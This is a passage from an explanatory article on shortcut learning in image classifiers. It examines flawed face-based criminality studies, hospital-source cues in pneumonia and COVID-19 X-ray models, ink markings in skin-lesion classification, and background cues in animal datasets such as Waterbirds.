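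Wu and Zhang also said that, as far as they knew, the criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity photographs, like those on a driving licence, and not police mugshots. Organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. Wu and Zhang gave these details as a defence, to show that the pictures were not selfies. The details also confirm that the two sets were taken for different purposes, which was the starting point of Bergstrom and West's argument.

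They told critics who had noticed white collars on the non-criminals that the classifiers were given only the face. They apologised for not having controlled for the men's social and economic status, and expected accuracy to fall if they did. They also conceded that treating court convictions as a true record of criminality had been "a serious oversight". Despite these concessions, the revised paper makes a stronger claim than the original. The first abstract said the results "produce evidence for" inferring criminality from faces, while the final one says they "empirically establish" it.

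### What the validation tests exclude

Wu and Zhang had run tests to challenge their own result, and complained that critics ignored them. In the most important test, they randomly labeled each man in the same photographs criminal or non-criminal, with equal odds, and repeated the whole procedure. Average accuracy was 48%, about the same as guessing.

The test makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. If a fault in the procedure had let the classifiers see the test photographs during training, they could have memorised each man's label, and this would have worked for random labels too. The cross-validation had already made this kind of error unlikely, because memorised details do not help with new photographs.

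The random-label test cannot rule out a difference in photograph source as the explanation, because random labels break the link between source and label. A classifier that could detect only whether a picture came from a website or from the police would do very well with the real labels, since every website picture is labeled non-criminal and every police picture criminal. With random labels, about half the pictures from each source are labeled criminal, so the classifier could only guess. It would show the same difference between chance and high accuracy that Wu and Zhang observed.

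They wrote that only the "intrinsic separability" of the two sets could explain the jump. That is true of the photographs, but it does not follow that the two groups of men can be told apart by their faces.

In the revised paper, Wu and Zhang also address the possibility that each camera had left its own faint pattern of noise. They added random noise to the pictures to drown out any such pattern. At the highest level, where people could see the noise, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%. This is still well above the 60.7% from always answering "non-criminal", so camera noise is probably not the whole explanation. The loss of almost 13 points is harder to interpret, because the added noise would have hidden fine facial details as well as traces of the camera.

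The three older methods provide a stronger argument against camera noise. When they used only the positions of landmarks such as the eye and mouth corners, they still scored between 79% and 84%. Camera noise can hardly change these positions, but smiling moves the corners of the mouth, so expression remains a plausible shortcut.

As a last check, Wu and Zhang took four casual photographs of each of ten male students in different surroundings. The classifiers gave consistent answers more than 83% of the time. The paper does not report how often the answer was "criminal", which could have been a useful external test because the students were presumably not criminals and the photographs came from a new source.

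None of this work tested the effect of changing a man's expression. The researchers could have photographed the same men with neutral faces and with smiles, under the same conditions, or edited only the mouth in existing pictures, and then checked whether the network's answer changed with the smile. Neither they nor Bergstrom and West did this, so no test has shown that the network used smiles. The smile hypothesis remains an inference, though it fits the origin of the photographs and the two mouth measurements, and it is much more plausible than the idea that criminality shows in the face.

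### Expression, source and conviction

Critics have pointed to three faults in the paper, each of which needs a different remedy. One is that the non-criminals may have smiled more or just looked more relaxed. Researchers could remove this cue by using only neutral faces and having people who did not know the labels check that the expressions were neutral.

Even without the smiles, the two groups' photographs would still come from different sources, and expression is only one effect of that difference. A company photographer may use different lighting, stand at a different distance or retouch the picture. The men organisations choose to show on their websites may also be better groomed or better paid than average. Bowyer and colleagues stress that the source matched the label for every photograph in the collection, so a network could use any consistent difference between the sources, even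 one nobody has thought of. The remedy is to take both groups' pictures from the same source.

The source of a photograph can also affect how accurately people judge faces. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which people guessed whether strangers were rich or poor. They were right about 57% of the time with pictures from dating websites, but only 51.5% with pictures taken under standard conditions. Most of their small advantage over chance disappeared when the people in the pictures no longer controlled how they appeared.

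The third fault, using conviction as a label for criminality, would remain even if the photographs were perfectly matched. Bergstrom and West point to research showing that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. Most of that research comes from the United States, but they suggest that Chinese judges may have similar biases. If so, a classifier trained on convictions could learn which faces make a court more likely to convict. In Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is Dangerous Game*, psychologist Alexander Todorov describes similar effects in lending, where people who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates.

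No test on new photographs with the same kind of label would reveal this fault, as with the Amazon hiring tool that learned from past human decisions. The fault is also worse than the word "conviction" suggests, because 330 of the 730 men were wanted suspects. The paper calls all 730 convicted criminals without saying whether the suspects had earlier convictions.

Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person: before the idea of a crime occurs to him, after he has decided to commit it, after committing it, in prison, and after his release. A developer has to decide which to label "criminal". Labelling all of them implies that he was born a criminal. If the label changes at some point, the developer must believe that the decision, the crime or the conviction altered his face. The same act can also be a crime in one place or year and legal in another, as with marijuana in the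 United States. They conclude that no labelling makes sense, which would mean that the face contains no intended feature for a network to find.

That argument is strong against a universal facial sign of criminality, but it does not rule out every weak correlation between faces and convictions. Poverty or a hard life might leave traces in a face and also make a conviction more likely, in which case a classifier that detected those traces would be measuring hardship.

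### Why a positive result would mean little

Wu and Zhang accused journalists of a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Some reports implied that a man whom the classifier labelled "criminal" had a 90% chance of being one. That ignores how rare criminals are in the population. Wu and Zhang assumed that the classifier detects 89% of criminals, wrongly flags 7% of other men, and operates in a country where 0.36% of people are criminals. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged man is a criminal:

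chance = (0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

A population of 100,000 men would include 360 criminals. The classifier would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 of the other 99,640 men. Only 4.39% of the 7,295 flagged men would be criminals.

The arithmetic is correct, but two of the inputs are doubtful. Detecting 89% of the criminals and wrongly flagging 7% of the others would give 91.4% accuracy on their collection, but they reported 89.51%. They seem to have used the accuracy as the detection rate. Correcting this would lower the result only slightly, to about 4.2%.

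The base rate matters more. Wu and Zhang give China's crime rate as 0.36% but do not say whether that covers one year or a lifetime. If 5% of men committed a crime in their lifetime, the same formula would give 40%.

The calculation is a good argument against putting the classifier to use, which Wu and Zhang said they strongly opposed, but it does not resolve the criticism of their experiment. A rise from 0.36% to 4.39% would still be twelvefold, so the calculation depends on the assumption that faces carry a good deal of information about crime.

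It also assumes that the two error rates, which come from the original collection, hold for the general public. They would not if the network was detecting the source of a photograph, because it would then flag criminals and non-criminals equally often among men photographed in the same way. A positive result would leave the chance at 0.36%.

### Mugshots and other people's snapshots

A second paper on the same task reported 97% accuracy, but its data had an even clearer fault. Hashemi and Hall withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note* (2020). Their only stated reason was that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using human biometric data. Bowyer and colleagues showed in detail why the accuracy figure meant so little.

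Hashemi and Hall took 5,000 "criminal" images from a US government collection of mugshots and 5,000 "non-criminal" images from five other face databases. The mugshots were paper prints digitised with one model of camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. The mugshots were originally grey and stored in a format that keeps every detail, while the other images were originally in colour and stored in a format that discards some detail. Each difference matched the label in every case, so a network could reach a very high score by learning any one of them.

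The criminal images also included fewer women, 204 compared with 1,273 in the non-criminal images. A rule that called every man a criminal and every woman innocent would have been right for about 61% of the images. The "criminal" label was also unreliable, because US police take mugshots at arrest, before a court has decided whether the person is guilty.

Hashemi and Hall had noticed that the sources differed, but wrote that such differences were negligible in most cases and might have "slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues tested how large the contribution could be. They trained a support vector machine to distinguish 1,721 images in the same mugshot collection from 1,721 in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face database. The classifier received only a summary of the directions of edges in small patches of each image. It scored 95.86% on held-out images, almost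 as high as Hashemi and Hall's network.

They then gave this classifier 689 pictures from a third database, FERET, which they expected to include almost no convicts. The classifier called 63% of them criminals. The held-out test score alone could have passed for a success, but this external test showed that it was misleading. The experiment does not show which cue Hashemi and Hall's network used, but it does show that the difference between databases alone can produce a similar score.

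Bowyer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject any paper in which the images for different labels come entirely from different sources. This rule would have ruled out both this paper and Wu and Zhang's. It would not have fixed the problems with the labels, and images from a single source can still differ in hidden ways.

They suggest better experiments for researchers who still want to try. One would crop pairs of similar-looking people from the same group photograph, so that the camera, lighting and occasion are the same. Another would compare identical twins when only one has a criminal record. Identical twins inherit the same facial structure, so a classifier that could tell them apart would probably be detecting expression, grooming or the effects of their lives, which would not support Lombroso's idea of the born criminal.

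Studies of human judges have had the same flaw as the machine-learning papers. In a Cornell University study that Wu and Zhang cite, people could tell some criminals from non-criminals, but the criminals appeared in mugshots and the non-criminals were students photographed on campus. According to Bowyer and colleagues, a later Cornell study used photographs from one source for both groups, and people then did only a little better than chance.

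In 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict criminality from a picture with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. The announcement caused so much controversy that the university removed it at the researchers' request and said they were revising the paper.

### Impressions and stereotypes in newer models

In their reply, Wu and Zhang said that they had only wanted to find out whether machines could learn people's first impressions of a face. Their experiment was badly suited to this because its labels came from police records, not from anyone's impressions. A study of first impressions would ask people to rate the faces and train a model to predict the ratings. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a model of apparent personality with this more modest aim. It includes a warning that the predicted traits reflect how others perceive a person,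 not the person's real character, and are unsuitable for important decisions.

General-purpose models that handle both images and text raise a related problem, since people can ask them to judge a face without first training them for the task. *FairLens* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such models draw unsupported conclusions about a person's trustworthiness or threat level from the face alone.

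In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave AI-generated portraits to two commercial image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, and asked them to make each person look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. One version of the request forbade mugshot styling, signs and placards. The models complied more than 97% of the time. A separate classifier told the two sets of altered faces apart with 71% to 87% accuracy, but did about as well as guessing when it had to separate two halves of the same set.

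The people in these pictures don't exist, so none of them has committed a crime. The classifier could only have learned how the image models depict criminals, which presumably reflects stereotypes in their training data. Its best score is close to the 89.51% that Wu and Zhang took as evidence about real men.

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test the 2016 paper lacked. They generated 500 realistic faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one visible attribute at a time, such as the hairstyle, glasses or clothing. Six models then chose one description from each pair, including "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" and "honest" or "fraudulent".

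About 15 attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total change, and clothing style had the largest effect. Judgments of wealth and style changed most, and judgments of personality changed less. The clothing results are harder to interpret than the rest because showing an outfit required a full-body picture, which changed more than the clothes. All 500 original faces had neutral expressions and none of the edits added a smile, so this study also leaves the effect of smiling on these models' judgments untested.

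## Hospital scans and skin photographs

Medical researchers often pool images from several hospitals to get enough examples for training. The hospitals use different equipment, and some treat sicker patients than others, so a network that can tell where an image comes from can also estimate how likely the patient is to have the disease. In Wu and Zhang's collection of faces, the source of an image always matched its label. The hospital usually predicts the label less reliably, but researchers can measure its effect on the network's results by changing the mix of hospitals or by testing the network at a new one.

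The main experiments described here date from 2018 to 2021 and used convolutional networks of that period. Their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the experiments show in detail how this kind of shortcut works.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

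The researchers give two likely reasons for the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because a program labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Some of the gap may therefore reflect labelling habits rather than disease, but a network could lower its training loss by learning either.

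Zech and colleagues started with a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They trained one copy on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both, and kept the Indiana images for an external test. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUC of each network.

| Training images | Tested at the NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
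|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from both, by far the best result. On images from only one of the hospitals, however, it distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it about as well as the network trained at that hospital alone. Most of its advantage on the combined images therefore came from comparing patients at different hospitals.

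The drop to 0.815 in Indiana was statistically significant and would have mattered in practice. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the mixed test and 77% in Indiana.

Even so, the network trained on pooled data scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either of the other networks. Pooling made the held-out score misleadingly high without obviously making the network worse at a new hospital. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

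### How a hospital becomes a sign of disease

A calculation shows how much of the 0.931 a network could get without looking at the lungs. The mixed test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At each site's overall pneumonia rate, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 270 of the NIH images would show pneumonia, leaving about 5,520 and 21,800 without it.

Suppose that a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and treats images from the same hospital as ties. Now pick one image with pneumonia and one without, both at random:

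- In 73% of such pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- In 25%, both come from the same hospital, and the rule can only guess.
- In the remaining 2%, the rule ranks them the wrong way round.

Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on the actual test set and got 0.861. Using the hospital's name alone therefore gave a higher AUC than the pneumonia networks had within either hospital.

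A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system from the image. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, more than 99.9% in each case, and for 737 of 771 Indiana images.

One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens differ between hospitals. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that these other traces may come from how each hospital takes, processes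 or compresses its images.

The same problem can arise inside a single hospital. Another network could distinguish portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with their colours inverted, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

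### Changing the disease rates on purpose

To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each collection.

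The table's column for the hospital alone gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from the rates as before. The other two scores are the researchers' results.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
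| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from its own hospitals. When the rates differed, its held-out score rose, but the gain disappeared in Indiana. The held-out score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so clearer images at one hospital would be an unlikely explanation. This is strong evidence that the networks used hospital identity to predict pneumonia.

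The Indiana scores also fell as the rates moved apart, which suggests that the networks learned less about the lungs when the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. This part of the result is less certain because the confidence intervals for those scores overlap.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups tried to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few X-rays of patients with the disease were available, so several groups took those from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this nearly the worst possible case because each image's source perfectly matches its label, as in Hashemi and Hall's collection of faces.

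DeGrave and colleagues built a representative network and trained many variants of it instead of testing the published networks. They did this because other groups had released instructions for building their models but not the trained models, one of the team told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, 2021).

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 using two datasets. The first, built in the usual way, combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. In the second, both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the images without COVID-19 came from one hospital and the others from several. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but DeGrave and colleagues report that they lost half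 of their predictive performance on the Valencia images. Networks trained on the Valencia images also scored high on held-out images and low on the first dataset, so collecting both kinds of image in the same region had not removed the problem.

The researchers checked several other possible causes of this drop. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently. Many images in the first came from publications and probably showed clear signs of the disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Valencia images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

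They then looked for the cues in three ways. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally use to diagnose COVID-19.

A saliency map can miss a cue, so the researchers next trained a generative network to make images from one class look like those from the other. They also trained it to reverse each change, which discouraged it from altering more than necessary. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This showed that the changes included the features the networks used, but not how much each one contributed.

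The third method was to change one feature of an image and measure how the prediction changed. The researchers exchanged the left or right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without COVID-19, the effect was enough to raise an estimated probability of the disease from 0.1% to 99.9%. In the other, it was enough to lower a probability from about 94% to 6%. For comparison, they exchanged 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the other image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. These figures come from individual images and do not give an average effect, but they show directly that the networks responded to the markers and to the patient's position.

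*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found a similar drop in performance for three published designs, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVID-Net. All had AUCs above 0.93 on a public benchmark but did clearly worse on external data. A clinical review of 500 saliency maps found that the networks often focused on bones and soft tissue.

### What a good external score can hide

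Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray was taken from, on new data. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can use sex as a cue in both. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both of the researchers' datasets. Some of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore have come from shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected signs of the disease.

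Some COVID-19 detectors may have relied less on shortcuts than others. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network with an AUC of 0.82 in its internal test and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets. This stability is more reassuring than a near-perfect score that falls sharply on outside data. However, at the single threshold its developers used for every test, the network detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases, both internally and externally.

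Physics World reports that DeGrave and his co-authors recommend that every institution supply images both with and without the disease. The pneumonia experiment shows that this is not enough by itself. Mount Sinai and the NIH each supplied both kinds, but the hospital was still an excellent cue because their pneumonia rates differed. Balancing the rates removes that cue, but developers would also have to balance them across departments and machines, and they can do so only for differences they know about.

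### Ink and rulers on the skin

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious patch of skin with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the ink affected a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network's developers had trained it on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths.

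The researchers photographed 23 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and 107 harmless moles, each with and without ink. They also cropped the images to remove the markings. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Image | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

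Because the lesion was the same each time, this is an intervention test, which gives much clearer evidence than comparing marked and unmarked patients. Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest this may be because melanomas had more markings than moles in the training images, but they don't report having checked.

The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose. Every lesion in the marked set had ink, which raised the scores of both melanomas and moles, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, a marked mole might score higher than an unmarked melanoma. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than even the unmarked ones, so the framing of the picture or something else in the surrounding skin must have affected the network as well.

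In 2017, Esteva and colleagues introduced a skin-cancer classifier, trained on about 130,000 images, that performed about as well as 21 dermatologists. According to a press report quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often beside cancers. Branwen points out that the researchers' paper does not mention the problem and that it is unclear how they found or fixed it. Without figures or a described test, the ruler story is much weaker evidence than the ink experiment.

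### Whether the ink is a shortcut at all

Branwen doubts that either example shows a real fault. Ink and rulers are signs that a doctor was worried, and doctors have good reasons to worry. He questions whether dermatologists will stop measuring worrying lesions. If doctors keep marking and measuring them after the network comes into use, the ink and rulers will still predict cancer, and a network that uses them may be more accurate.

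The objection is fair, because a cue that still works when the network is in use is not a shortcut feature. Winkler and colleagues put ink on harmless moles whether or not a doctor would have marked them, so their experiment shows what the network responds to but doesn't measure how many mistakes it would make in a clinic.

Without ink, however, the network already detected 22 of the 23 melanomas, so ink could help it find at most one more. It would also raise about four extra false alarms for every ten harmless moles that doctors marked. Missing a melanoma is much worse than a false alarm, so relying on ink could still be worthwhile if doctors marked few harmless moles. A different threshold or a sample with melanomas that are harder to detect could also change the balance.

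A second difficulty is that the doctor already knows about the ink. If the mark raises the network's score, the score partly repeats the doctor's suspicion, and the doctor may mistake it for an independent opinion. Zech and colleagues describe a similar case with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat this condition with a chest tube, which a network may learn to detect. The network could then do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

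Branwen proposes a field trial in which several hospitals use the network and follow every case until they know whether the lesion was benign or malignant. If the network performed considerably worse than in the original tests, something would be wrong, possibly its response to ink. The hospitals would need to follow every case because checking only the lesions the network flagged would not reveal the cancers it missed.

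That trial would show whether the network works in practice but could not isolate the effect of the ink. Doctors could isolate it by photographing each lesion before and after deciding whether to mark it, and recording their own opinion before seeing the network's answer. If the network were more accurate on the second photographs, the ink would be informative in ordinary use. If the network then added nothing to the doctors' recorded opinions, it would only be returning information they already had. The trial should also include places where people photograph lesions differently, since a patient who photographs a mole at home is unlikely to use ink or a ruler.

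In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) took a step towards such a trial by studying how well a commercial network classified suspected melanomas in Australian primary care clinics. Such a study can measure accuracy under real conditions, but finding out whether ink markings change the network's classifications requires comparing marked and unmarked images of the same lesions.

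### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Some developers no longer rely on held-out scores alone. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* (2026) warns that its held-out results may be too optimistic, so its developers also tested their network on a separate dataset, where it was 93% accurate.

Researchers still cite held-out results on pooled data as evidence that a model will work widely. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (2025) reports that a model found more than 98% of COVID-19 cases in cross-validation, on data from 87,231 patients in 19 countries. Even with this much data, cross-validation cannot rule out that the model relied on a cue linking an image's source to the disease.

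Researchers are also studying how a hospital could spot a model's individual errors after adopting it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes two networks trained on NIH images to detect 14 findings, one convolutional and one a vision transformer, a newer design. Their average AUCs on held-out NIH images were 0.847 and 0.837. The experimenters then tested both networks on images from Stanford and Hanoi. For each answer, they recorded how close the network's score was to its threshold, how much the score changed when they altered the image slightly, and how much the saliency map focused on the relevant anatomy. Doctors have to decide whether to trust the answer for one patient, so a reliable warning about individual errors would help them more than an average score.

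Pretraining on a large image collection does not necessarily prevent these shortcuts. The main networks in the pneumonia and COVID-19 experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, yet both learned cues from the hospital data. ImageNet is small by current standards, and a model pretrained on far more medical images might rely on such cues less. But if developers then adapt that model with images in which the hospital predicts the disease, recognising the hospital will again reduce its training loss.

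## Animals classified by their backgrounds

Many animals live in one kind of place, so the background of a photograph often indicates which animal is in it. Animal pictures are easier to experiment on than X-rays, because researchers can cut an animal out of one picture and paste it into another.

Two popular examples are a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them and a horse detector that relied on a copyright notice. Researchers built the wolf classifier to fail, and the horse detector was not a neural network. Delzer and Bender list both in their introduction as examples of spurious correlations in image classification, but don't mention these facts.

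### The wolf in the snow and the horse with a tag

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted to know whether people would notice that a classifier relied on the wrong feature. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on the output of an early layer of an existing image network for these photographs. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

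Early layers mostly detect simple patterns, so the classifier had little information about the shape of a wolf. Its failure is almost no evidence of what a full network would learn from a large collection.

The experiment examined how people judged the classifier. The researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with explanations marking the parts that had most influenced each answer, and answered the questions again.

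| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

The shortcut in the horse detector was accidental. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that feeds a statistical summary of a picture's small patches to a simple classifier. Both did very well on held-out pictures.

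The researchers made heatmaps with a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output score among the pixels. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher-vector model's heatmap highlighted a corner where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had text like this, and nobody had noticed.

The researchers confirmed the difference by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

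The neural network had a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers found the shortcut with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a tool that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine each group. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

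### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows and the labels a commercial recognition service gave them. The service's first label for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow". Its top five labels for the two pictures taken by the sea included "beach" and "water" but not "cow", although one list included "mammal". These examples illustrate the problem, but three photographs are too few to measure it.

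To measure the effect of backgrounds, Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Biologists leave these cameras in one place to photograph passing animals automatically, so the background at each camera hardly changes and no photographer chooses a flattering view. The same species appear throughout the region. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures that the same ten cameras had taken on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras.

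| Pictures used | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The known cameras offered a shortcut much like the hospitals in the pneumonia data, because each camera recorded its own mix of species.

Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than twice the rate at known ones. A cropped picture still contains some background, and the cameras also differed in their angle and type of flash. Cropping might have helped simply by making small animals larger. The experiment therefore shows that the network did worse in new places, but not how much of the drop came from relying on the background.

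Taken as a whole, the new cameras recorded a similar mix of species to the known cameras, so the researchers rejected a difference in species mix as the explanation.

Labelling pictures from every new site by hand takes biologists a long time, so Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a two-step method in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. A general detector first finds any animal in the picture, whatever its species. Biologists then label a smaller set of pictures from the new region to train a classifier for the species there. Researchers are still working on models that transfer between regions without this extra step. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates one such model on pictures from the African savanna and on Beery's pictures from the American Southwest.

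### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built an artificial dataset called Waterbirds to separate the background from everything else that changes between places. They cut birds out of a standard collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". The water backgrounds showed oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds showed bamboo or broadleaf forest.

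In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups, which add up to 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The test data had equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water backgrounds, so that the rare combinations had enough examples for a reliable score. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

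Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with the usual objective of minimising average loss. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it describes conditions in which most birds are in their usual surroundings.

Average accuracy hides errors on small groups because it weights each group by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of those images, so a network that misclassified 40% of them would lower its average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

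A rule that used only the background would average 95% accuracy, with 0% in its worst group. The network must therefore have used the bird to some extent. It had also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which suggests that it memorised some exceptions as well as using the background.

A newer measurement shows a similar gap with a smaller network. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a simple classifier using the features of an ImageNet network correctly classified 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

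### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to change what training minimises. In place of the average loss over all images, they used:

worst-group loss = the largest of the four groups' average losses

This approach is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Earlier researchers had proposed it for other problems. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the training program gives each group a weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and then repeats these steps:

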